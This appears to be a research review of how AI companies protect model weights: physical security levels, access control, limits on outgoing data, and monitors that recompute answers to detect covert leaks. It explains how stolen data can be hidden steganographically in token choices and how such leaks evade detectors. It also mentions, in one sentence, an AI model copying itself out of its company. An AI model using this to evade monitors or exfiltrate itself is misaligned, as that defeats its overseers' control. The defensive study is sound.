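Javaheri and colleagues found something similar with a simple attack. They had a weak model write plausible full reasoning from summaries and final answers, then trained a student with three billion parameters on the result. The invented reasoning didn't have to match the original. After distillation from an open teacher, this student was behind one trained on the teacher's real reasoning, but it had essentially caught up on the harder maths tests after reinforcement learning. The attack also worked about as well as training on the real reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

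Their explanation is that distillation mainly widens the range of problems a student model can solve given many attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more frequent. Rough reasoning is enough for distillation as long as it sometimes leads to a correct answer.

Withholding reasoning therefore seems to delay a capable copier more than it stops one. It should be a greater obstacle to someone who can't afford reinforcement learning, which takes more computation than any other part of training after the initial stage. OpenAI's result at the largest budget is also a good reason to keep the protection, since someone planning a cyberattack might well let a model work on it for a long time. Javaheri and colleagues tested smaller models, and only on maths, so their experiments don't rule out such an advantage. Summaries can also keep passwords and other secrets in the reasoning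 from leaking.

Removing still more from the output would hurt customers directly. Allouah and colleagues write that the outputs that make a model useful can also make it easier to imitate. A proof with missing steps is less useful to an extractor, but also to a mathematician, who can switch to a competitor that provides the whole proof.

### Sharing indicators between companies

Extractors can also switch providers. Suppose a useful answer costs an extractor 1 cent at company A and 1.2 cents at company B, and the two are equally good for training. If A's new defences raise the cost there to 5 cents, the extractor can move to B and pay only 20% more than before. The extractor's cost will rise further only if B improves its defences too. Zhipu's switch away from Fable roughly followed this pattern.

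An extractor who wants a skill that only one model has may stay with its provider even if copying becomes more expensive. For skills that many models have, the cost of copying depends largely on the least protected provider.

Sharing indicators, which are technical traces of a campaign such as network addresses or a repeated prompt, helps the weaker providers catch up. If one provider finds a prompt template in a million requests, another can search for it on the first day of a campaign instead of waiting for a pattern to emerge in its own traffic. OpenAI shares indicators with other model providers, and after the July campaign it gave its findings to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels, according to Tom's Hardware. The American agencies want cloud platforms and routing services to join in, because extractors spread their requests over all of them.

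Sharing can also spread mistakes. If companies exchange lists of banned customers and act on them automatically, a customer wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to every leading model at once. Companies would reduce that risk if they exchanged the evidence instead and each compared it with its own records, but this would take longer.

The least protected provider may be another service that offers the same model. OpenAI worked with outside services to disrupt accounts that used its models through them, but in September it still had to ensure that the versions its partners hosted had the same protections as its own.

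## Which physical controls protect the buildings and machines that host a model?

Even a detector that caught every extraction query would not help against stolen weights, because a thief who has the file can run the model on other machines, where the provider sees no queries and has no account to ban. The file is also easy to carry. RAND (2024) noted that some leading models already took up a terabyte or more, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Physical controls are good at keeping strangers away from the file but much weaker against staff who are allowed to enter, hardware altered before delivery, and states willing to use force.

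Machines that store encrypted weights still need guards, because someone who reaches a machine can attach a device that records the password or key when an authorised person next types it.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights. Seven are forms of physical access, from walking up to a server to a military takeover. Others, such as bribery and picking up a machine's radio signals, also depend on people and buildings more than on software.

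The researchers sorted attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", from OC1 (the weakest) to OC5 (the strongest). They used the experts' opinions to estimate how likely one operation of each grade was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Bribing or persuading an employee scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting a trained agent hired scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

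A low score is less reassuring for a company with many enemies. If each of five independent attempts has a 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one will succeed.

Each security level describes a system that should stop the matching grade of attacker. The table lists the main physical measures that each level adds to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical measures added |
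|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A standard cloud provider's guarded data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors, and cameras, alarms and guards at the offices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from public space, frequent sweeps for intruders (hourly, for example) and routine ones for unauthorised devices (monthly) |
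| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | A separate room, no phones or laptops nearby, and enough checks that no two people can get in without further approval |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards, nobody alone with the machines, and frequent inspections of every device (weekly, for example) |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if it should still work when all the others have failed. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing, two would both fail 1% of the time and four would all fail 0.01% of the time. Real layers are rarely that independent, because one bribed manager may hold the keys to several.

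The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The rows for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses.

### From the fence to the rack

A fence won't hold a determined intruder for long. It is more useful for revealing the intruder early, because guards can only prevent a theft if

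time the intruder still needs after the first alarm > time the guards need to arrive

Suppose a thief needs four minutes to get from the fence to the server room, two to open a locked cage and three to remove a server. Guards who are five minutes away will arrive four minutes before the thief finishes if a sensor on the fence alerts them, but two minutes after the thief finishes if the only sensor is inside the cage.

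*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for sites that host AI models, drawing on ICD 705, the American rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Any machine with network access to protected models must be in a "Red Zone", a sealed area with sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in an approved container, presumably because the container would delay an intruder.

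These measures should stop most burglars, but not a group that can overpower the guards. In 2007, robbers incapacitated the guard at a data centre in Chicago and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. RAND notes that the robbery was the site's fourth break-in in two years.

At the entrance, the draft standard requires a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. The second door opens only after the first has closed and the system has checked the person inside, so a borrowed badge alone isn't enough to get through. Sensors check for a second person, so an intruder can't follow an employee in. But electronic locks can have flaws, such as one researchers found in a widely used hotel system that let them copy master keys. A mantrap also doesn't stop an employee who plans to steal something.

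Many companies rent space in shared buildings, where a locked cage separates their racks from other tenants'. The cage stops another tenant's technician from opening the wrong server, but it doesn't block sound, radio waves or the view. For SL4, RAND considers a separate room the minimum, so a cage in a shared hall is not enough. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the most sensitive machines need their own rack, room or building.

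Cameras record intruders and may deter them, but hacked cameras can help them. Activists once broke into a very large number of cameras made by the security company Verkada and could watch live and archived video. A burglar with the same access could look for blind spots or switch the cameras off before going in.

Inspectors can look for drill holes, replaced cables and unfamiliar devices to find tampering that the cameras missed. If an attacker plants a device at a random time, it stays in place for an average of three and a half days with weekly inspections and about 15 days with monthly ones. Either period is long enough to record a password, so inspections limit the damage but do not prevent it.

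### Visitors, staff and what they carry

Almost all data centres need cleaners, electricians and repair technicians. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank installed devices that recorded what employees typed. They hoped to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

Under the draft SL5 standard, only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. One of them must accompany any other visitor, including a supplier's technician, and the company logs what visitors do. This would stop an impostor from working unobserved. It is less effective against a real technician who has taken a bribe, since an escort may not know enough about a cooling unit or network card to notice an unnecessary part.

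The two-person rule also protects against the escorts themselves. Suppose two of 50 cleared employees work for the same foreign agency. If employees choose their own partners, these two can work together whenever they like. If the company picks each pair at random, the chance of picking those two is 1 in 1,225, or about once every 13 months with three shifts a day.

Vetting should reduce the number of such employees. For all five levels, Thiergart and colleagues propose a long disclosure form modelled on the American government's form for security clearances. The upper two levels add interviews with the employee and people who know them. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But it can use only the records that a private employer may lawfully see, and the researchers doubt that this is enough against the most capable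 states. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely employers monitor their staff.

An attacker may threaten honest employees into helping, so RAND's SL5 extends physical protection to senior officials and people who handle sensitive material. Some of them may need guards outside work.

People can also bring in dangerous equipment without knowing it. RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. In 2008, malware from a USB device found in a car park infected computers at the US Department of Defense. For SL4, RAND says a company should ban phones, laptops and USB sticks near the weights and remove unused USB ports or fill them with glue. These rules protect against careless employees and spies with simple tools, but not against an altered device that arrives as part of an approved delivery.

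### Discarded drives and spare copies

A thief can get data without entering the building if drives leave it with readable data on them. If a data centre has 10,000 drives and 1% fail each year, it has to replace about two a week, and a repair company may want the old ones back. The provider can record each drive's serial number, check it when the drive comes out, and have two people watch a machine shred it. This prevents anyone from recovering data from the rubbish, which RAND describes as easy and low-risk, but an employee could still copy a drive before handing it over for destruction.

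Losing a drive is far less serious if the provider has encrypted it and keeps the key elsewhere. Destroying retired drives is still a sensible second safeguard, because a mistake in the encryption may be discovered years later.

The provider also has to know where every copy of the model is. RAND's separate list of basic controls for weights recommends regular backups, and each backup is another copy to guard. During training, the system saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that it can restart after a fault. A 90-day run that saves one a day could leave 90 copies, and the last few would be nearly as valuable as the finished model. RAND includes forgotten copies among its 38 attack methods, because an attacker who finds one does not have to get past the controls protecting the original.

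### Radio waves, power and sound

Computers give off signals that depend on what they are doing. Security specialists call these signals emanations, and the American government calls the subject TEMPEST. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes attackers who measure a server's fan power, the sounds its processor makes or the electromagnetic field around it. In one Cold War operation, the CIA studied the signals from an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.

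Attackers are unlikely to get a whole model this way, because the signals carry so little information. At one bit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years, but copying a 256-bit key that unlocks them would take just over four minutes. Researchers have used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract keys from a computer in another room. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are.

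Distance is the simplest protection. At SL4, RAND keeps the machines away from windows, untrusted devices and thin walls shared with outsiders. Thiergart and colleagues add metal shielding around the Red Zone and, for the machines that hold the most sensitive weights, shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels. In decibels,

attenuation = 10 × log₁₀( power without shield / power with shield )

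so 100 decibels means that only one ten-billionth of the power gets out. If radio power falls with the square of distance, a spy one metre from a shielded rack would receive about as much as one 100 kilometres from an unshielded rack.

The draft standard requires 100 decibels of shielding from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, though Thiergart and colleagues are not yet sure that racks need that much. Shielding only works if nobody leaves a door open or drills a hole for a new cable. Signals can also leave through the power line, so the standard calls for equipment that smooths the building's electricity supply. To make tapping harder, network cables that carry traffic from these machines out of the Red Zone have to run through hardened pipes with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted.

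### Machines altered before delivery

These controls protect a machine only once it reaches the site, but an attacker may have altered it in the factory or on its way to the data centre, in which case guards would let it in. The CIA and German intelligence exploited similar trust in a supplier for decades by secretly owning Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries. Lee also lists a 2018 supply-chain attack on the server maker Supermicro, but that case is disputed.

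Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to keep an inventory of suppliers, check for counterfeits and inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. They also want buyers to test a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work.

Sampling is a poor way to find a few altered chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 contain a hidden device, a buyer who inspects 100 has less than a 10% chance of picking at least one of them. The buyer would need to inspect about 2,600 to have a 95% chance. If someone altered the design itself, every chip would contain the flaw, but inspectors might not recognise it because they would have no clean chip for comparison.

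Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from any one of them. The draft standard requires this for the encryption devices that link separate sites, which must come from two manufacturers and work one after the other. An attacker would have to defeat both. For AI chips there are few manufacturers to choose from, so buyers have less power to demand changes. (Chips can also use encryption and self-checks to protect weights from whoever holds the machine.)

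### Power, cooling and management systems

Data centres use networked controllers to run their cooling, electricity and fire protection. An attacker who takes over these controllers can shut the servers down by letting them overheat. The attacker may also be able to steal data if the controllers connect to the network that holds it. Attackers entered the network of the retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. National security experts told RAND that such low-tech equipment is full of weaknesses.

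Putting the controllers on a separate network closes that route into the servers. It doesn't protect the cooling, and the company that maintains the cooling may still want to connect from outside. Readings from the power system could also show when particular machines are busy. How to separate Red Zones that share power, cooling and fire protection is one of the open questions Thiergart and colleagues list.

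Servers have a similar controller, called a baseboard management controller. This small built-in computer lets an administrator restart or reconfigure the server remotely. If one administrator can manage thousands of servers this way, an intruder who steals that administrator's access can do the same without getting past the fence or guards.

### Why construction has to start years ahead

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Building a data centre takes much longer than six months, so the first version of the standard focuses on what takes longest to prepare.

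A Red Zone needs a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling that muffles speech and blocks radio signals. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them, and every opening for air, power or fire pipes has to preserve the barrier. An architect can plan for this fairly easily in a new building. In a working data centre, builders would probably have to move racks and disconnect cables and pipes, and the company would lose the use of expensive machines during the work.

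Companies have to request security features for chips even earlier, because the manufacturer has to include them before it sends the design to the factory. If a new chip takes three years from first plans to delivery, a company that wants it by the start of 2029 had to request those features by the start of 2026, before the draft standard appeared in March of that year.

The requirements are written as an overlay, a list of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to change. The company would certify its own buildings, through its chief security officer or a site manager. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this self-certification gives compared with government accreditation. An officer whose employer is losing money on an idle building will be under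 pressure to approve it.

The standard describes a network with no outside connections and no publicly accessible parts, so it suits a company that trains models and uses them internally. A provider of a hosted model could copy the walls, guards and inspections, but it couldn't meet the whole standard and keep its API open to customers. In the talk *Security* the year before, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open problem whether companies could keep serving models at SL5 at all.

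### What ordinary data-centre standards leave out

Most data centres already follow some security standard, but that says little about whether they could protect weights from a state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains leading models. It concludes that they work well in the settings for which their authors wrote them, but that nobody designed them for AI training. The gaps include several of the weak points above:

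- The standards seldom call for adequate protection against emanations outside classified sites.
- They don't sufficiently cover the security of checkpoints.
- Management controllers can spread a single break-in across a whole cluster of servers.
- AI chips, network cards and switches all run firmware (built-in software) that the operator has to trust.
- Monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with the traffic between AI chips.

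The foundation suggests that companies start with the strictest of the three baselines that NIST, the American standards agency, draws from its catalogue of security controls, and add what AI training requires. Thiergart and colleagues go further and plan to build on the controls that the US military requires for secret data in the cloud.

NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) starts lower. It assumes that an organisation has put only the middle baseline in place, though NIST has asked for comments on that assumption. The two don't directly conflict, because the outline covers organisations that use or adapt predictive AI, such as a bank that scores loans, and few spies would break into a building to steal a loan model. But a company that hosts a leading model shouldn't assume the middle baseline will keep its weights safe.

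The foundation's analysis also covers only training data centres with a single owner and a single user. A hosted model may run in many buildings, some owned by cloud companies with other customers. The gaps there are probably larger.

### The level that AI companies reach

AI companies don't publish their security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, while some were still at a much lower level. This was a personal estimate, and Thiergart works with these companies' security staff but also campaigns for more security. The estimate is a year and a half old, and companies may have improved since.

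If the estimate is still roughly right, most leading developers can keep out ordinary criminals but can't count on stopping a determined insider or a foreign intelligence agency. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer at Google, a company known for good security, who took more than 500 documents about chip design.

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI have since contributed to the draft standard. Their involvement shows that both companies take the goal seriously, but it doesn't show how close either is to reaching it.

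### Attacks that stop a service and attacks that steal

In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near the third, in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). They disrupted about 60 cloud services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and caused problems for customers including several large banks. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) cites analysts who see the strikes as a new kind of warfare as AI gains strategic importance.

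The drone strikes disrupted service, but they are no evidence that thieves can get into data centres, since a drone can't copy the data on a server it destroys. They do show that providers need to plan for deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Amazon divides each region into zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The drones put two of the three Emirati zones out of action, and Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* points out that the design allows for the loss of only one. If each zone were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, two particular zones would be down together only 0.01% of the time, but an attacker can target both at once.

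Protection against such attacks can make theft easier. A provider that runs its model in ten regions can survive the loss of two, but it has ten sets of weights to guard. If each site had a 1% chance of a theft each year, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be almost 10%, compared with 1% for a single site.

An attacker might also shut down a service in order to steal the model. RAND describes how engineers rushing to repair a system could connect an outside device to a network that should stay isolated. At SL5, RAND recommends keeping the security rules in force even while the service is down, which would be very hard for a company with millions of customers waiting.

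An attacker may instead want to capture the building intact. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. No private company's guards could prevent that. The draft SL5 standard suggests that chips could erase sensitive data when they detect tampering, which might still keep the weights from whoever captures the machines.

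## Who can reach the weights, and how much data can leave?

A thief who logs in from a desk doesn't have to get past guards or locked rooms. So providers let very few people read the weights, require a second person's approval each time, and limit how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. The approval should stop most thieves who control a single account, but not two employees working together. The limit on outgoing data slows both kinds of thieves but can't stop them completely, because a hosted model has to send answers to its customers, and a thief can hide pieces of the weights in those answers.

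### Few copies and few readers

RAND recommends keeping a central inventory of models to track every copy, and storing weights on secure servers rather than local devices. Under the principle of least privilege, employees get only the access their jobs require. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't need full read access, so a company can give its staff an interface that runs the model without releasing the weights. A tester needs only the model's answers, and a researcher studying how the model works may need only the internal values from one layer.

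For the few people who do need the weights file, temporary access is much safer than permanent access. If 30 engineers can read the weights at any time, an attacker can target 30 accounts for all 720 hours of a month, or 21,600 account-hours. If those engineers instead make 60 requests a month in total and get two hours of access each time, the attacker has only 120 useful account-hours, 180 times fewer.

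### One request to read the weights

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3, its own level of protection, designed mainly to defend against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main controls, including "two-party control" over access to weights.

Suppose an engineer has to find out why a saved model produces garbled answers. Under controls like those that Anthropic and RAND describe, the request would go as follows:

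1. The engineer logs in on a company laptop with a hardware key, a small device that has to be present at login. An attacker who has only the password can't get in.
2. The access system checks the engineer's role. Someone from the billing team couldn't even make the request.
3. The engineer names the file and explains why reading it is necessary.
4. A second employee reads the explanation and approves or refuses.
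5. The system opens access for a limited time, such as two hours, and then closes it automatically.
6. The engineer examines the file on a secure server, without downloading it.
7. The system records each step in a central log.

| Check | Attacker who controls the engineer's account | Engineer and approver working together |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | Stops a stolen password, but not malware on a laptop that is already logged in | No obstacle |
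| Role | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| Second approval | Works if the approver questions the request | No obstacle |
| Time limit | The attacker has to act within two hours | The pair can make another request |
| Log | May reveal the theft afterwards | Shows an approved request with a plausible reason |

An attacker with malware on the engineer's laptop may not need to fool the approver. The malware can wait until the engineer gets a genuine approval, then copy the file during the same two hours. To make this harder, Anthropic allows only listed programs to run on its devices, and expects this to block less sophisticated malware. An attacker can also just make a request, because an approver who has seen 200 honest requests in a row may not read the next one carefully.

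A dishonest engineer whose approver is also dishonest passes every check. A company can make this less likely by choosing the approver at random, as with the two-person rule inside the building. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also requires that at least one of the two people who authorise an operation on the weights come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

An administrator who controls the approval software might switch it off. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest that companies could enforce the rule with cryptography, by splitting a key between two people. For example, if the key is 1011, one person can hold the random string 0110 and the other 1101. Adding the two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives the key. Neither person can learn anything about the key from their own string, so there is no approval step for the administrator to remove.

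### Insiders, logs and software

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. The engineer in the example is therefore outside its scope. Two-party control still makes theft harder for such an engineer. Anthropic promised to improve its protection against sophisticated insiders but did not claim to have solved the problem.

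The draft SL5 standard requires vetting of staff and places obligations on them that grow with their access. Staff at the third of five levels must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth must accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, though their first draft of the standard contains no measures specifically against it.

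The log can expose a dishonest administrator only if that person can't edit it. One solution is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes. Each entry can also include a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry makes all the later fingerprints wrong. But a log can't recover weights once they have been copied. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

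A thief can also avoid the request system by changing the software that serves the model. The servers running it read the weights without anyone's approval, so a few added lines of code could copy the weights. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and each change must carry a cryptographic signature identifying its author. It uses Claude to help review routine changes. Like the reviews of access requests, these reviews depend on how closely the reviewer pays attention.

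### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Once a thief can read the file, the remaining obstacle is getting it out. The minimum time is

time = size of the weights / rate of outgoing data

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. The last column shows the same model compressed to a quarter of its size.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
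| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |

Answers are much smaller than the weights. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so sending 50 tokens a second to each of 10,000 customers takes only 2 megabytes a second. The provider can cap outgoing traffic at that rate without affecting those customers. A thief would then need almost six days to remove the terabyte of weights, even using the entire connection.

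Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and did not publish the rate. It said that unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft in progress, and that its security systems can then block the traffic. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems. It also thought it might one day have to move the weights to a network with no outside connections.

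Some large transfers are legitimate, such as copying a new model to another data centre. The provider has to exempt these from the limit, and a thief can try to use the same exemption. Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls among its remaining work.

### Ways around the limit

The simplest way to shorten the transfer is to compress the weights. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to four cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually makes the model only slightly worse. If the provider built its model by adjusting a public one, the thief may need only the differences between the two, which can be much smaller than the full model.

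A limit on each server is also too weak if the thief controls many of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. At 10 kilobytes a second each, they would send the whole terabyte in less than three hours. The provider therefore has to limit the total data leaving all the servers.

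A thief can stay below any limit by spreading the theft over months. The provider may accept this, since a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. But the limit does not protect very small secrets. RAND points out that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out in their head. To protect the ideas behind training methods, RAND emphasises compartmentalisation, where each employee learns only part of the secret.

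The model's answers are the hardest traffic to block because a thief can hide data in them. Suppose the model's next word could be "big" or "large", with almost equal probability. A thief who controls the server can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice who is an ordinary customer receives a sensible answer and reads the bits from the word choices. Hiding data in something that looks innocent is called steganography. A filter for strange text won't catch it because the answers read normally.

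### Checking answers by recomputing them

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to detect these choices. The random numbers that a model uses to pick its words come from a starting value called a seed. If the provider records the seed, a second, trusted server can work out which token the model should have chosen:

chosen token = the i with the largest l_i / T + g_i

Here l_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and g_i is a random offset that the seed determines. With T = 1, suppose "big" has a score of 2.0 and an offset of 0.3, while "large" has a score of 1.9 and an offset of 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the answer should contain "large", and finding "big" instead would indicate a problem.

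The explanation may be harmless, since chips add numbers in different orders depending on how busy they are, which affects rounding and can change which of two values as close as 2.3 and 2.4 comes out larger. The check therefore has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced. If k tokens are acceptable at some position, a thief can send at most log₂ k bits there. In the researchers' experiments, only about 2% of positions left any real choice. If each of those allows two tokens, the thief can send an average of 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits in a 500-token answer.

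The trusted server can read a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token, so checking an answer takes much less compute than generating it. The server also needs to check only a random sample. A provider that sends 1 terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry stolen data and the server checks one message in a thousand, it will examine about 5,000 of the messages with stolen data each day.

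For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity and still pass the check. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1 terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. This share is an upper limit, so a real theft would probably take longer.

The check's false alarm rate is less clear. The researchers put it below 1% in their abstract but at 0.01% later in the paper. If the rate applies to each token, a 500-token answer would produce at least one false alarm 99% of the time at a rate of 1%, and 5% of the time at a rate of 0.01%.

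### Combining evidence from many answers

A follow-up study suggests that the rule can't serve as an immediate alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied it to streams of 250 answers from four models and raised the alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It flagged at least 98% of the honest streams. It also missed every leak by a thief who couldn't read the seed. (Warr works at Anthropic and is an author of both studies. The original study had left open how to combine results from many tokens.)

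The new method builds up evidence gradually. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

1 + λ (A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding doesn't easily explain, and 0 otherwise. The rate q is a cautious estimate of how often this happens in honest answers, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other answer by 0.8. If one honest answer in ten is suspicious, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If a leak makes every second answer suspicious, the score passes 200 after about 14 answers.

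The researchers set the alarm at 200 because honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating q raises that maximum chance to 1 in 100. In practice, they averaged seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as suspicious.

This method caught every leak by a thief who couldn't read the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who can read the seed is much harder to catch, because they can limit the leak to places where two tokens are nearly tied and rounding could explain either choice. The table shows the share of these harder leaks that the method caught within 250 answers, and the bits sent per token.

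| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The two models at the bottom produce more large mismatches in honest use, which makes theft harder to detect. Both activate only some of their parts for each token, and a rounding difference might change which parts they use. But four models are too few to show that this design causes the extra mismatches.

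These results are more worrying for small secrets than for weights. At 0.030 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits into about 17 answers of 500 tokens. Sending a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens, or almost nine months of output from a provider serving a trillion tokens a day. The monitor would check far more than 250 answers in that time and might well detect the leak, unless the suspicious answers stayed within the honest rate. The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that customers keep sending the same mix of prompts, so the provider would have to measure the honest rate again whenever that mix changed.

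Recomputation checks only the words of an answer, so it would miss bits that a thief encoded in the timing by slightly delaying some packets. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief has no channel besides the words, that the trusted server is honest, that nobody can alter the logs, and that the thief can't predict which answers the server will check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a design for letting outsiders verify what a data centre computes, adds a gateway device to remove signals hidden in timing, analogue properties and the headers of network messages.

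### Weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a company network that has no outside connections. An enclave would contain only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model. Hardware limits the rate of outgoing data, so the limit should hold even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft.

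A limit on outgoing data of about 6.3 kilobytes a second would make copying out a 1-terabyte model take five years. At four bytes per token, that allows roughly 1,600 tokens a second, enough for 32 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. The company can fit more answers within the limit by removing the model's reasoning before they leave, or by summarising results inside the enclave. Even then, the limit is far too low for a popular chatbot. An internal research team could work within it if most of the team's experiments ran inside the enclave.

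Research would be slower in the enclave, however, because engineers can't write and run code interactively. The company has to test and sign every program first. If approval takes a day, a bug that needs ten attempts to fix takes at least ten days instead of an afternoon. To limit these delays, the draft standard lets staff and AI models experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network, but without direct access to the protected weights.

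Training across several sites becomes especially difficult because each enclave must fit in one building and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted drives. In ordinary training, the machines exchange updates after every step, which is too often for a courier. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a method called DiLoCo in which groups of machines train separately and synchronise only occasionally, for example every 100 steps. If a step takes 30 seconds, the groups would still need to synchronise every 50 minutes. With one delivery a day, they would have to train separately for 2,880 steps at a time. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily synchronisation by courier as a speculative option and acknowledge that training across sites may prove infeasible.

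### RAND's secure inference data centres

A data centre that only runs finished models doesn't have to support research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for this, intended to reach SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can make it carry data backwards.

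Prompts could enter through one diode and answers leave through another. An intruder who reached the incoming link could send commands but couldn't extract anything through it. A thief could still hide data in the outgoing answers, so the site would need a limit on outgoing data.

The design also relies on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a component meets its specification. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, which is a good reason to include as few features as possible. Each proof covers only the exact version that engineers analysed, so updating a component requires a lot of new proof work.

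RAND considers the design feasible today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it judged that no one could yet reach SL5. Both judgements may be right, because a site that runs one finished model has much less to protect than a company that trains new ones. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the feasibility of the whole system is still untested.

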